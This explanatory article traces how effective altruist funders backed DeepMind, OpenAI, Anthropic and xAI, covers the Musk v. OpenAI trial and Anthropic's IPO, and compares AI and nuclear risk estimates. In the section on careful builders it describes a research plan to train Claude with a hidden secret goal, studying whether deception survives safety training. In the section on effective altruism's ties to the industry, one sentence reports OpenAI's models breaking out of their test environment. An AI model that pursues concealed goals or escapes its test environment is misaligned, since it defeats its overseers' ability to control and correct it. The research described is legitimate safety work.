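Gulf News, which printed the same story, described FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", while Reuters, on its own site, calls the foundation "a major donor". The second description is fairer because of Buterin's donation two years earlier.

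No leading lab announced a pause in the six months that followed, and in July 2023 Musk unveiled his own AI company, xAI.

### What FLI asks for now

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) no longer needs Musk's money. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than three times his known gifts to it, and funded itself mainly from its endowment. Of that spending, $26.7 million went to grants to charities. FLI still thanks Musk in its *Finances* for the seed funding of 2015, but it refuses donations from any company trying to build AI that matches humans in all areas. It names two such companies, Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI".

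FLI has also moved from funding research to campaigning for laws, and its allies have changed accordingly. Many of the 2015 letter's supporters were AI researchers. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include FLI, a teachers' union, the technology institute of America's main union federation and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers asked governments to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The same month, leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), an FLI co-founder, welcomed their words on its behalf in *Statement* but wanted practical solutions to follow.

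FLI and Musk now disagree about who should supervise AI companies. In October 2025 FLI publicised a poll in which three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, and preferred oversight like that for medicines to industry self-regulation. Musk's July 2026 peer-review proposal is much closer to self-regulation.

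## How did this network come to found and fund AI companies?

In January 2015 Musk promised money to academics who would study how to keep AI safe, and that December he helped start OpenAI, a laboratory to build AI. Others in the network who thought that advanced AI might kill everyone invested in DeepMind, founded and funded OpenAI, and left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk later started xAI. Their reasoning hardly changed. They believed that someone would build the technology, so it was better for people who feared it to do so.

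### DeepMind

DeepMind started in London in 2010 to build a general learning machine, with no product in mind. That August two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran with Thiel's help, and met Thiel through it. In December his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half the company, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. The price was low because almost nobody else would invest. A prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that the idea was "just nonsense".

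Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Musk, whom Hassabis had reportedly persuaded to worry about AI, held about 3%. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million to $650 million, Founders Fund still had 27% of the shares, more than any one of the three founders. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* uses British company filings to estimate that the fund's stake was worth about $164 million, a hundred times what Thiel's foundation has given MIRI.

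Musk said he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them. His DeepMind shares may have let him follow the company's work until Google bought it, but they would have given him little control, because the founders always held a majority on the board.

Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had backed AI early, when others thought it absurd, but it also helped bring about DeepMind's sale to Google. In 2013 it promised $10 million towards a $65 million round and then backed out, and Hassabis found a replacement only when DeepMind was close to missing payroll. The scare made him look again at an email from Google. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, told him he could spend his career trying to build something like Google, or join Google and use its resources to build general AI. Musk came to fear Google's control of AI more than any other company's.

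### OpenAI and the quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Page. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, by Gold, Delouya and Maruf, reports that Musk testified in 2026 that Page did not care enough about AI safety and had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. This account served Musk's case, but he was not alone in worrying about Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

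Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk says he chose the name, and that "open" stood for open source, meaning anyone could use and inspect the work. Its charter promised technology for the public benefit and no private gain. Openness was also part of its safety plan, on the reasoning that a technology everybody has can't make one company all-powerful.

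Effective altruists were doubtful. Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. Its listed sources included "Should AI Be Open?", an essay in which Scott Alexander worried that if advanced AI was dangerous, giving it to everyone would make matters worse.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, and wrote that he would "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". In a reply to his lawsuit, OpenAI said he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. The figure given for his donations at the trial was $38 million. Musk therefore supplied less than a third of the nonprofit's donations. He also recruited Sutskever from Google, and says that Page never spoke to him again.

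Early in 2017 the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, far more than donors would give. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, Musk agreed that summer that a for-profit company was the next step, and in the autumn he demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. The others refused. Musk testified in 2026 that he had not objected to a for-profit arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". When OpenAI's lawyer later confronted him with emails in which he had backed a for-profit structure and a takeover by Tesla, he complained that the questions were "designed to trick me".

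Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said at the time that Tesla's growing interest in AI might create a conflict for him, and that he would continue to donate and advise. It did not mention the founders' fight over control, which OpenAI (2025) made central to its account when it countersued him. Both explanations may be true.

The same notice announced Tallinn as a donor and Julia Galef, a co-founder of the rationalists' training centre CFAR, as an adviser. After Musk left, the board had four members, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

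### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Karnofsky's board seat came with a grant. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement in which it would give $10 million a year for three years and Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance jointly with one other director. The $30 million total was three times what Musk had pledged to FLI and nearly as much as he gave OpenAI in all.

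Open Philanthropy (2017) explained on its grant page that it expected the money alone to probably do good, but that its main reason for the grant was the partnership, which would give it a say in how OpenAI handled safety. OpenAI was one of the two leading laboratories outside academia, along with DeepMind. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The staff also reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk. This was a good forecast, as OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six years later.

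At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, but Karnofsky, who would oversee OpenAI's safety work, still shared a home with people who did it.

From the rationalist side, Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI wanted the endorsement of the best-known funder in AI safety more than the money, and that other safety groups could infer their relative standing from the size of their own grants.

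Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have existed without it and would have turned to investors sooner. They add that Karnofsky made room on the board for talk of safety and governance, but that they can't give details in public. Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did, but outsiders can't check the answer without those details.

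The nonprofit's board used its power once, in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever played a key part, and one of the directors who voted with him, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and Sutskever and Toner lost their seats. A board seat gave directors much less power than it had seemed to in 2017, because they could not make the staff and investors accept the chief executive's dismissal.

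### Anthropic

By then some of the people closest to Open Philanthropy had left OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreeing with Altman about OpenAI's direction, including how it released and sold its models. They wanted a company that put safety first.

Its links to effective altruism are easy to find. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic himself. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists others:

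- Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell have publicly signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Askell was once married to William MacAskill.
- Ben Mann, who came from OpenAI with the founders, wrote a post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".
- Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group together.

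Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, according to AFP's October 2026 guide to the movement, *Effective Altruism*. He may mean only that he does not call himself an effective altruist. He advised the movement's largest funder, signed its best-known pledge and hired people from it, so his denial is better evidence of the movement's reputation since Bankman-Fried's fraud than of where his ideas came from.

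Investors from the same circle helped fund the company at its start. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in its first round in 2021. Bankman-Fried's firms bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in 2022, which the administrators of his bankrupt companies later sold to repay creditors. Tallinn believes the founders sought out such investors because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have since moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting from it personally.

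Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* and UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* report that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and made earlier promises to charity worth very large sums.

| Who has promised | What | Rough value |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share |
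| The company | 5% of its shares, for a Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 a share |
| Employees | Shares for charities they choose | $23 billion |
| The company | Up to three shares for each one an employee gives | $53 billion |

The three lower rows add up to the $156 billion in the headline, which is an estimate by the news site TechCrunch. With the founders' pledge, the total is about $268 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026.

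The founders' pledges to give away shares are voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. They have not said when they will give or to whom. They would keep control after giving the shares away, because a special class of stock lets them jointly cast 50.1% of the votes as long as they keep 2% of their ordinary shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

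The beneficiaries will also be varied. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that the employees' money will mostly go to groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, in Dagens PS, cites a Financial Times figure of more than 60 current and former employees who have taken the 10% pledge, a small number for a company that now employs 5,300 people. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder would give to the Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children that is not a typical effective altruist cause.

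### xAI and the case against OpenAI

Musk came back to AI in 2023, when he signed FLI's call for a pause in March and unveiled xAI in July. This time he founded an ordinary company, with investors and no charity above it. It has since merged with SpaceX, his rocket company. He again justifies his work by presenting himself as the careful builder. "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," he told the court in 2026. He also admitted that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it trained its own AI on their output. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reports both remarks.

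Musk was in court because he had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024. OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and taken billions from Microsoft, and Musk alleged that its leaders had "stolen a charity". He wanted them removed, the new structure undone, and more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026.

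Musk brought up AI's dangers at once, though they were not the legal question. He told the nine jurors that AI could make everyone prosperous but "could also kill us all", and that he wanted the future to resemble *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. Fortune (2026) noted that he traced the whole story of OpenAI to Page's insult. His side also called Stuart Russell, who had sat beside him at EA Global in 2015, as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. Russell testified that the first company to build AI as capable as a human would gain a growing lead over everyone else, and that this winner-take-all struggle itself threatened humanity.

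Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep AI's dangers out of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers before the jurors came in, according to AP. She also observed that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. She later barred further discussion of extinction. This was legally sensible, since how likely AI is to destroy the world doesn't determine whether OpenAI broke a promise. But it also kept the jury from hearing the two sides argue about the reason OpenAI was founded.

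OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, attacked Musk's sincerity. "He never cared about AI safety," Savitt told the jury, according to Mint. "What he cared about was Elon Musk on top." Savitt also said that Musk would visit OpenAI every few weeks and occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough. Musk's warnings since 2014 make it hard to believe that he never cared. There is much stronger evidence that he wanted to be in charge, including Brockman's testimony that Musk said people "needed to know he was in charge".

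On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years for claims of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jurors concluded that he had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted the finding immediately. Musk wrote on X that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

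Musk was right that nobody had ruled on whether Altman and Brockman betrayed OpenAI's mission. But the evidence showed how a charity founded to make AI safe became a business. By 2017, both sides thought that staying at the forefront of AI would take billions of dollars and that only investors would provide the money. They fought over who would control the resulting business.

### The case for careful builders

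Anthropic's founders had another reason to build advanced models. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the company believed it couldn't lead on safety with theory and white papers alone. In one project from 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger planned to give a version of the company's model Claude two goals: a known one, to answer users helpfully, and a secret one, to say the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training method, in which people's ratings reward good answers, and see whether the secret goal survived. If it did, the usual safety training could fail to make a deceptive model honest.

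An experiment like this needs a model capable enough to conceal information, and in 2023 few people outside the big companies had one they could retrain. Researchers therefore need access to advanced models, but they need not work for the company that sells them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei offered outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its employees have, and Altman promised the same. If they keep their word, the need for access will be a weaker reason to found a company than it was.

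A careful company can also set an example and influence the law. When Amodei called on the industry to slow down that month, his company, Anthropic, was about to sell shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* speculated that the call might lower the price or delay the sale. An outside campaigner making the same call would have risked nothing and attracted far less notice. Anthropic still went ahead with the sale two months later, while Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year.

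Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help shape Claude's character, gives a candid defence of joining. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let any of them build superintelligence yet. He joined anyway because he expects others to build it regardless, and he feels worse when he imagines the same race without Anthropic.

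Carlsmith also concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety field's talent, that a salary and shares can bias judgment, and that his joining might lead people to trust the company more than they should. He negotiated the right to publish without approval on anything except his own work there. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, was not persuaded. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, and she called Carlsmith a sellout.

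### Did they speed up the race?

The critics' best evidence predates Anthropic. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. Any rival could use it as a guide to building better models. Google had invented the underlying design but held back from training on such a scale, and its executives treated large language models as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out. On this account, the people most worried about AI removed the main obstacles to building it. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by several years, but nobody has a good way to measure that.

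Tallinn has answered the narrower charge that he should not have invested in Anthropic. He argues that its founders could easily have raised money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. That spending matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares are worth most. He admits that investing also signalled approval, which made him hesitate, and that it may have helped Anthropic recruit. Wei Dai, a veteran of the rationalist forums, turned down the chance to invest partly for that reason.

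The money would probably have come anyway, as defenders of the funding argue. But if Tallinn's investment and Open Philanthropy's grant made no difference to how fast AI advanced, the money did little to make the companies safer either. Any benefit has to come from what the donors got in return. Open Philanthropy got a board seat for a few years and can't say much about what it did there. Anthropic's early backers made a fortune, while the founders kept voting control.

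The claim that "someone will build it anyway" becomes truer each time someone acts on it. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because Google had DeepMind. Anthropic's founders helped put OpenAI ahead, then started another company because they distrusted it. Musk started xAI after losing his influence at OpenAI. Each founder could reasonably believe they were adding one careful competitor to a race already under way. Together they turned a field led by one company into a contest among four, and Russell's point about winner-take-all incentives applies to all four.

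Anthropic's main safety promise is the clearest test of whether a careful AI company stays careful. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk until the required protections were in place, even if it had to stop while competitors went on. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to hold back on its own. Karnofsky led the work on the new version and argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. There is a case for the change, since a less careful company may take Anthropic's place if it stops alone. But that was also the argument for founding Anthropic, and if it excuses every later retreat, the company will never have to give up much for safety.

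### Is effective altruism too close to the industry to oppose it?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published a letter saying that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that suit it. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) names the psychologist Steven Pinker, two Nobel laureates and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among them. Less expected signatories included Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of building AI as fast as possible.

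*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) extended the charge to the whole movement on the day of the sale. Connor Williams argues that effective altruism "has grown too close to AI companies" and is too open to handing the future to AI, so "humanists" should take over the opposition. The second complaint is about values and could apply to someone who owned no Anthropic shares. Some effective altruists think that conscious machines could have lives worth as much as human ones, and critics fear that people who believe this will not fight hard to keep humans in charge. Musk says Page called him a speciesist for preferring humans, a preference Williams wants more people to share.

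Leaders of the movement had answered similar criticism ten days earlier, in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said its ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, called it a movement of shared values whose members interpret them differently. The strongest reply came from Nadav Brandes, a geneticist, who said that without these pioneers nobody would take the dangers of AI very seriously even now. That is a fair defence of what the movement did before 2020, but it does not answer the objection that its members now stand to lose a great deal of money if anyone stops the industry.

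Others accuse effective altruists of the opposite. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says groups tied to the movement form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, from a conservative student newspaper, alleges a premeditated campaign after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Much of its evidence consists of shared employers, donors and forum accounts, which show that people knew one another but not that anyone gave orders. The article also reports that about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter that month, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the government to slow the automated development of AI. This counts against Williams, because insiders can evidently oppose what their employers are doing, at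 least by asking the state to restrain every company at once.

Donors' grants are better evidence of how their AI investments affect their giving than what anyone says about it. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is also the main funder behind grants to MIRI, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Owning shares in an AI company therefore does not by itself stop a donor from funding its opponents. Elmore says that Coefficient Giving refuses to support PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". That motive is her inference, and a funder can turn down a campaign group for many other reasons. Transformer, which itself depends mainly on Coefficient's money, quotes a forecast from the movement's own forum that donors who work in AI will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Many of Anthropic's employees will have a better chance to prove that forecast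 wrong from spring 2027, when they can give away most of their shares.

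## How did effective altruist funders weigh AI against nuclear war?

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2015, but not nuclear weapons. That August and September, it published short investigations of both subjects. It never compared the two in a single calculation, but a reader could do so using its figures.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists compare problems by three tests. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already gets. A problem can do well on two tests and still be a bad use of money. For example, preventing earthquakes would be very valuable and hardly anyone works on it, but nobody knows how to do it.

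Neglect matters because the first donors to a field usually take the best opportunities. A common assumption is that each doubling of the money in a field buys the same amount of progress. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar goes a hundred times further in the smaller field. This gives a simple formula:

value of the next dollar = importance × tractability ÷ money already in the field

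According to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, American foundations gave about $30 million a year to work on nuclear weapons, with the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York each supplying about $10 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from other sources, had a budget of $17–18 million and spent about 90% of it on nuclear matters. Its nuclear spending and the foundations' grants came to about $46 million a year.

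The AI field was much smaller. Open Philanthropy found that MIRI had raised $1.24 million in 2014 and that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million. Musk had just given FLI $10 million for research. If we spread that over three years, it adds $3.3 million a year and brings the annual total to about $5.6 million.

The nuclear field was therefore about eight times as large. By the formula, the next dollar should go to nuclear work only if the importance of nuclear war multiplied by its tractability is at least eight times the same product for AI. For example, nuclear war could be eight times as important and equally solvable, or twice as important and four times as solvable.

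Without Musk's own gift, the AI field would have had about $2.2 million a year and the nuclear field about 20 times as much. The gift more than halved the advantage AI safety had from being more neglected.

The rule about doublings is only an assumption. If the value of the next dollar falls with the square root of the money in the field, nuclear war needs to score only about three times as high as AI, but if it falls with the square, more than 60 times as high. A very small field may also lack people to fund. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called AI risk "relatively thin" and was unsure what opportunities would remain once Musk's money was spent.

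### What the 2015 figures leave out

The largest omission is government money. America's National Nuclear Security Administration had a proposed budget of $12.6 billion, including $1.9 billion for non-proliferation (stopping more countries or terrorists from getting nuclear weapons). A separate office for detecting smuggled nuclear material had $304 million. If we add just this $2.2 billion to the nuclear side, nuclear war has to score about 400 times as high as AI instead of eight.

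That is too harsh on nuclear philanthropy, because governments and foundations pay for different things. Gary Samore, who worked on nuclear policy at Harvard, told Open Philanthropy that the American government spent very little on developing policy or educating experts. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014), Robichaud, who then made nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, argued that governments see nuclear dangers from a national perspective and can misjudge the effects of what they do. Independent researchers can look at both sides of a conflict. The right multiple is between eight and 400, depending on how much of a foundation's work a government dollar can replace.

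Open Philanthropy put no number on tractability, although the formula gives it as much weight as importance. In the nuclear field, foundations had paid for research behind the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, which set up an American programme to help the former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. The programme eliminated 7,514 warheads, about 15% of the American and Soviet total when it began. AI safety had no comparable success. Open Philanthropy and its advisers found it plausible that research would help, but they worried that other people might do the most important work decades later, when the danger was clearer.

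However, a field's past success doesn't show what the next donor can achieve. Open Philanthropy spoke to 12 people who knew the nuclear field and saw little promise in the obvious projects. Relations between Washington and Moscow were too bad for another round of arms cuts. Many universities and think tanks already worked on India and Pakistan, where its interviewees thought a nuclear war was most likely. Governments were already guarding nuclear material against terrorists. The main gaps were advocacy in America and policy work in other countries, but an American foundation would find the second hard to fill. Robichaud pointed out that even the best American campaign would not influence Vladimir Putin.

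Nuclear weapons were probably left off the list for this reason, not because Open Philanthropy thought nuclear war harmless. When it ranked global catastrophic risks in March 2015, it put biosecurity first and AI in the next group. It placed risks below these if they were very unlikely to disrupt civilisation in the next century, or if it had found less useful work on them that others weren't already doing.

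One of Open Philanthropy's reasons was that American and Russian arsenals had been shrinking since the Cold War and might continue to shrink without more donors. That now looks less likely, because New START, the last treaty limiting those arsenals, has expired and the two countries are not negotiating a successor.

### How likely is each catastrophe?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has also tried to estimate the odds of a nuclear war. Because it said "alongside", people could sign without agreeing on which danger was worse. As Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said, societies can manage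 several risks at once, but a funder with a limited budget still has to rank them.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord of Giving What We Can guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, which makes AI 100 times as great an existential risk. Some effective altruists estimate a larger gap. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, put the risk by 2100 at 50% from AI and 0.3% from nuclear war, but described these numbers as poorly thought out.

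A more systematic attempt came in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes some as experts on particular dangers and others as "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the superforecasters' median answers.

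| Outcome | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for killing a tenth of humanity, which is only a rough guide, gives a nuclear catastrophe about a 1 in 54 chance of ending in extinction and an AI catastrophe about a 1 in 6 chance. For the period up to 2030, they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause either outcome.

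According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several teams argued that a nuclear war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and leave people alive on remote islands and in the Arctic. Some teams argued that people in such places would also survive a hostile AI, because it would have little reason to hunt down people who posed no threat. But an AI, unlike a government at war, could have a goal that required killing everyone.

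The teams disagreed most about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophe this way, while others doubted that a global war would. The teams also noticed that many of the scientists who study nuclear winter campaign for arms control, and couldn't tell whether the research had led to the campaigning or the reverse.

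Open Philanthropy had considered the same question in 2015. Some scholars had argued that 100 warheads exploding over Indian and Pakistani cities could put up to a billion people at risk of starvation. Open Philanthropy thought this estimate was too high because China had large grain reserves, the crop models did not allow for farmers changing what they grew, and people could eat the grain that feeds livestock. It had not checked the climate research behind the estimate.

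### Does the answer depend on future generations?

The superforecasters' estimates show how much the ranking depends on longtermism. If there are eight billion people and a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of them, the estimates imply about 37 million expected deaths by 2100 from nuclear weapons and about 44 million from AI. If it kills 20%, the figures are about 69 million and 58 million. The two dangers are therefore about equally bad for someone who counts only people now alive. But someone who thinks that nearly all the value at stake lies in future generations will care mostly about extinction, which the superforecasters considered five times as likely from AI as from nuclear weapons.

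The experts gave higher numbers. The 13 nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8% and of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, while AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. The AI experts' figure for catastrophe was also higher than the nuclear experts', though by a smaller margin, so AI ranked above nuclear war on both measures. But each group was judging the danger it had chosen to study, and 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Given this, the nuclear experts' figure for extinction was surprisingly high, at more than five times Ord's figure for any existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

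Such small probability estimates may depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Practised forecasters are probably less easily misled, but nobody has shown that they are immune. Three months of argument between experts and superforecasters changed few minds. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their short-term record therefore gives no strong reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

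The AI forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% if AI able to do all human work cheaply arrived by 2070. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the 1% now seems the better guide to what they believed. It is about 13 times their figure for nuclear weapons, still far below Ord's ratio of 100.

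In October 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute released a survey of 151 nuclear experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe was ten million deaths, far fewer than the tournament's, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

Others have estimated the chance of a nuclear war of any size. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors by Christian Ruhl, combines several estimates into a probability of just under 1% a year. Hellman also suggested roughly 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war between 2022 and 2100 is about 54%. The superforecasters gave only a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, perhaps because they expected most nuclear wars to stay small. They also thought nuclear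 war was less likely than 1% a year, giving a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, or about 0.5% a year.

### What the funders did

Open Philanthropy gave little to nuclear work. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI and gave about $3 million to researchers at Rutgers University and the University of Colorado to model nuclear winter. The smaller grant was sensible, since uncertainty about nuclear winter is a large part of the disagreement over how bad a nuclear war would be.

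Meanwhile, the older foundations were leaving nuclear security. Of the seven funders that Open Philanthropy listed in 2015, the Sloan Foundation had already stopped and the Hewlett Foundation was winding down. MacArthur, one of the two largest, announced its withdrawal in 2020. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (2024) that this cut total philanthropy in the field from $50 million a year to $30 million. He pointed out that the film *Oppenheimer* had cost $100 million.

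MacArthur's reasons for leaving matter to any funder thinking of taking its place. In the late 2010s it had made a "big bet" on reducing the world's use of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs. The timing was bad, since President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Outside evaluators then found no clear path from the grants to the results MacArthur wanted. Some people in the field concluded that it had left because nuclear grants don't work. Ruhl, replying to Todd, disagreed. He said the evaluators had judged only the uranium and plutonium programme and had warned against applying their findings to the whole field. He understood that MacArthur had left because of internal politics and changing priorities.

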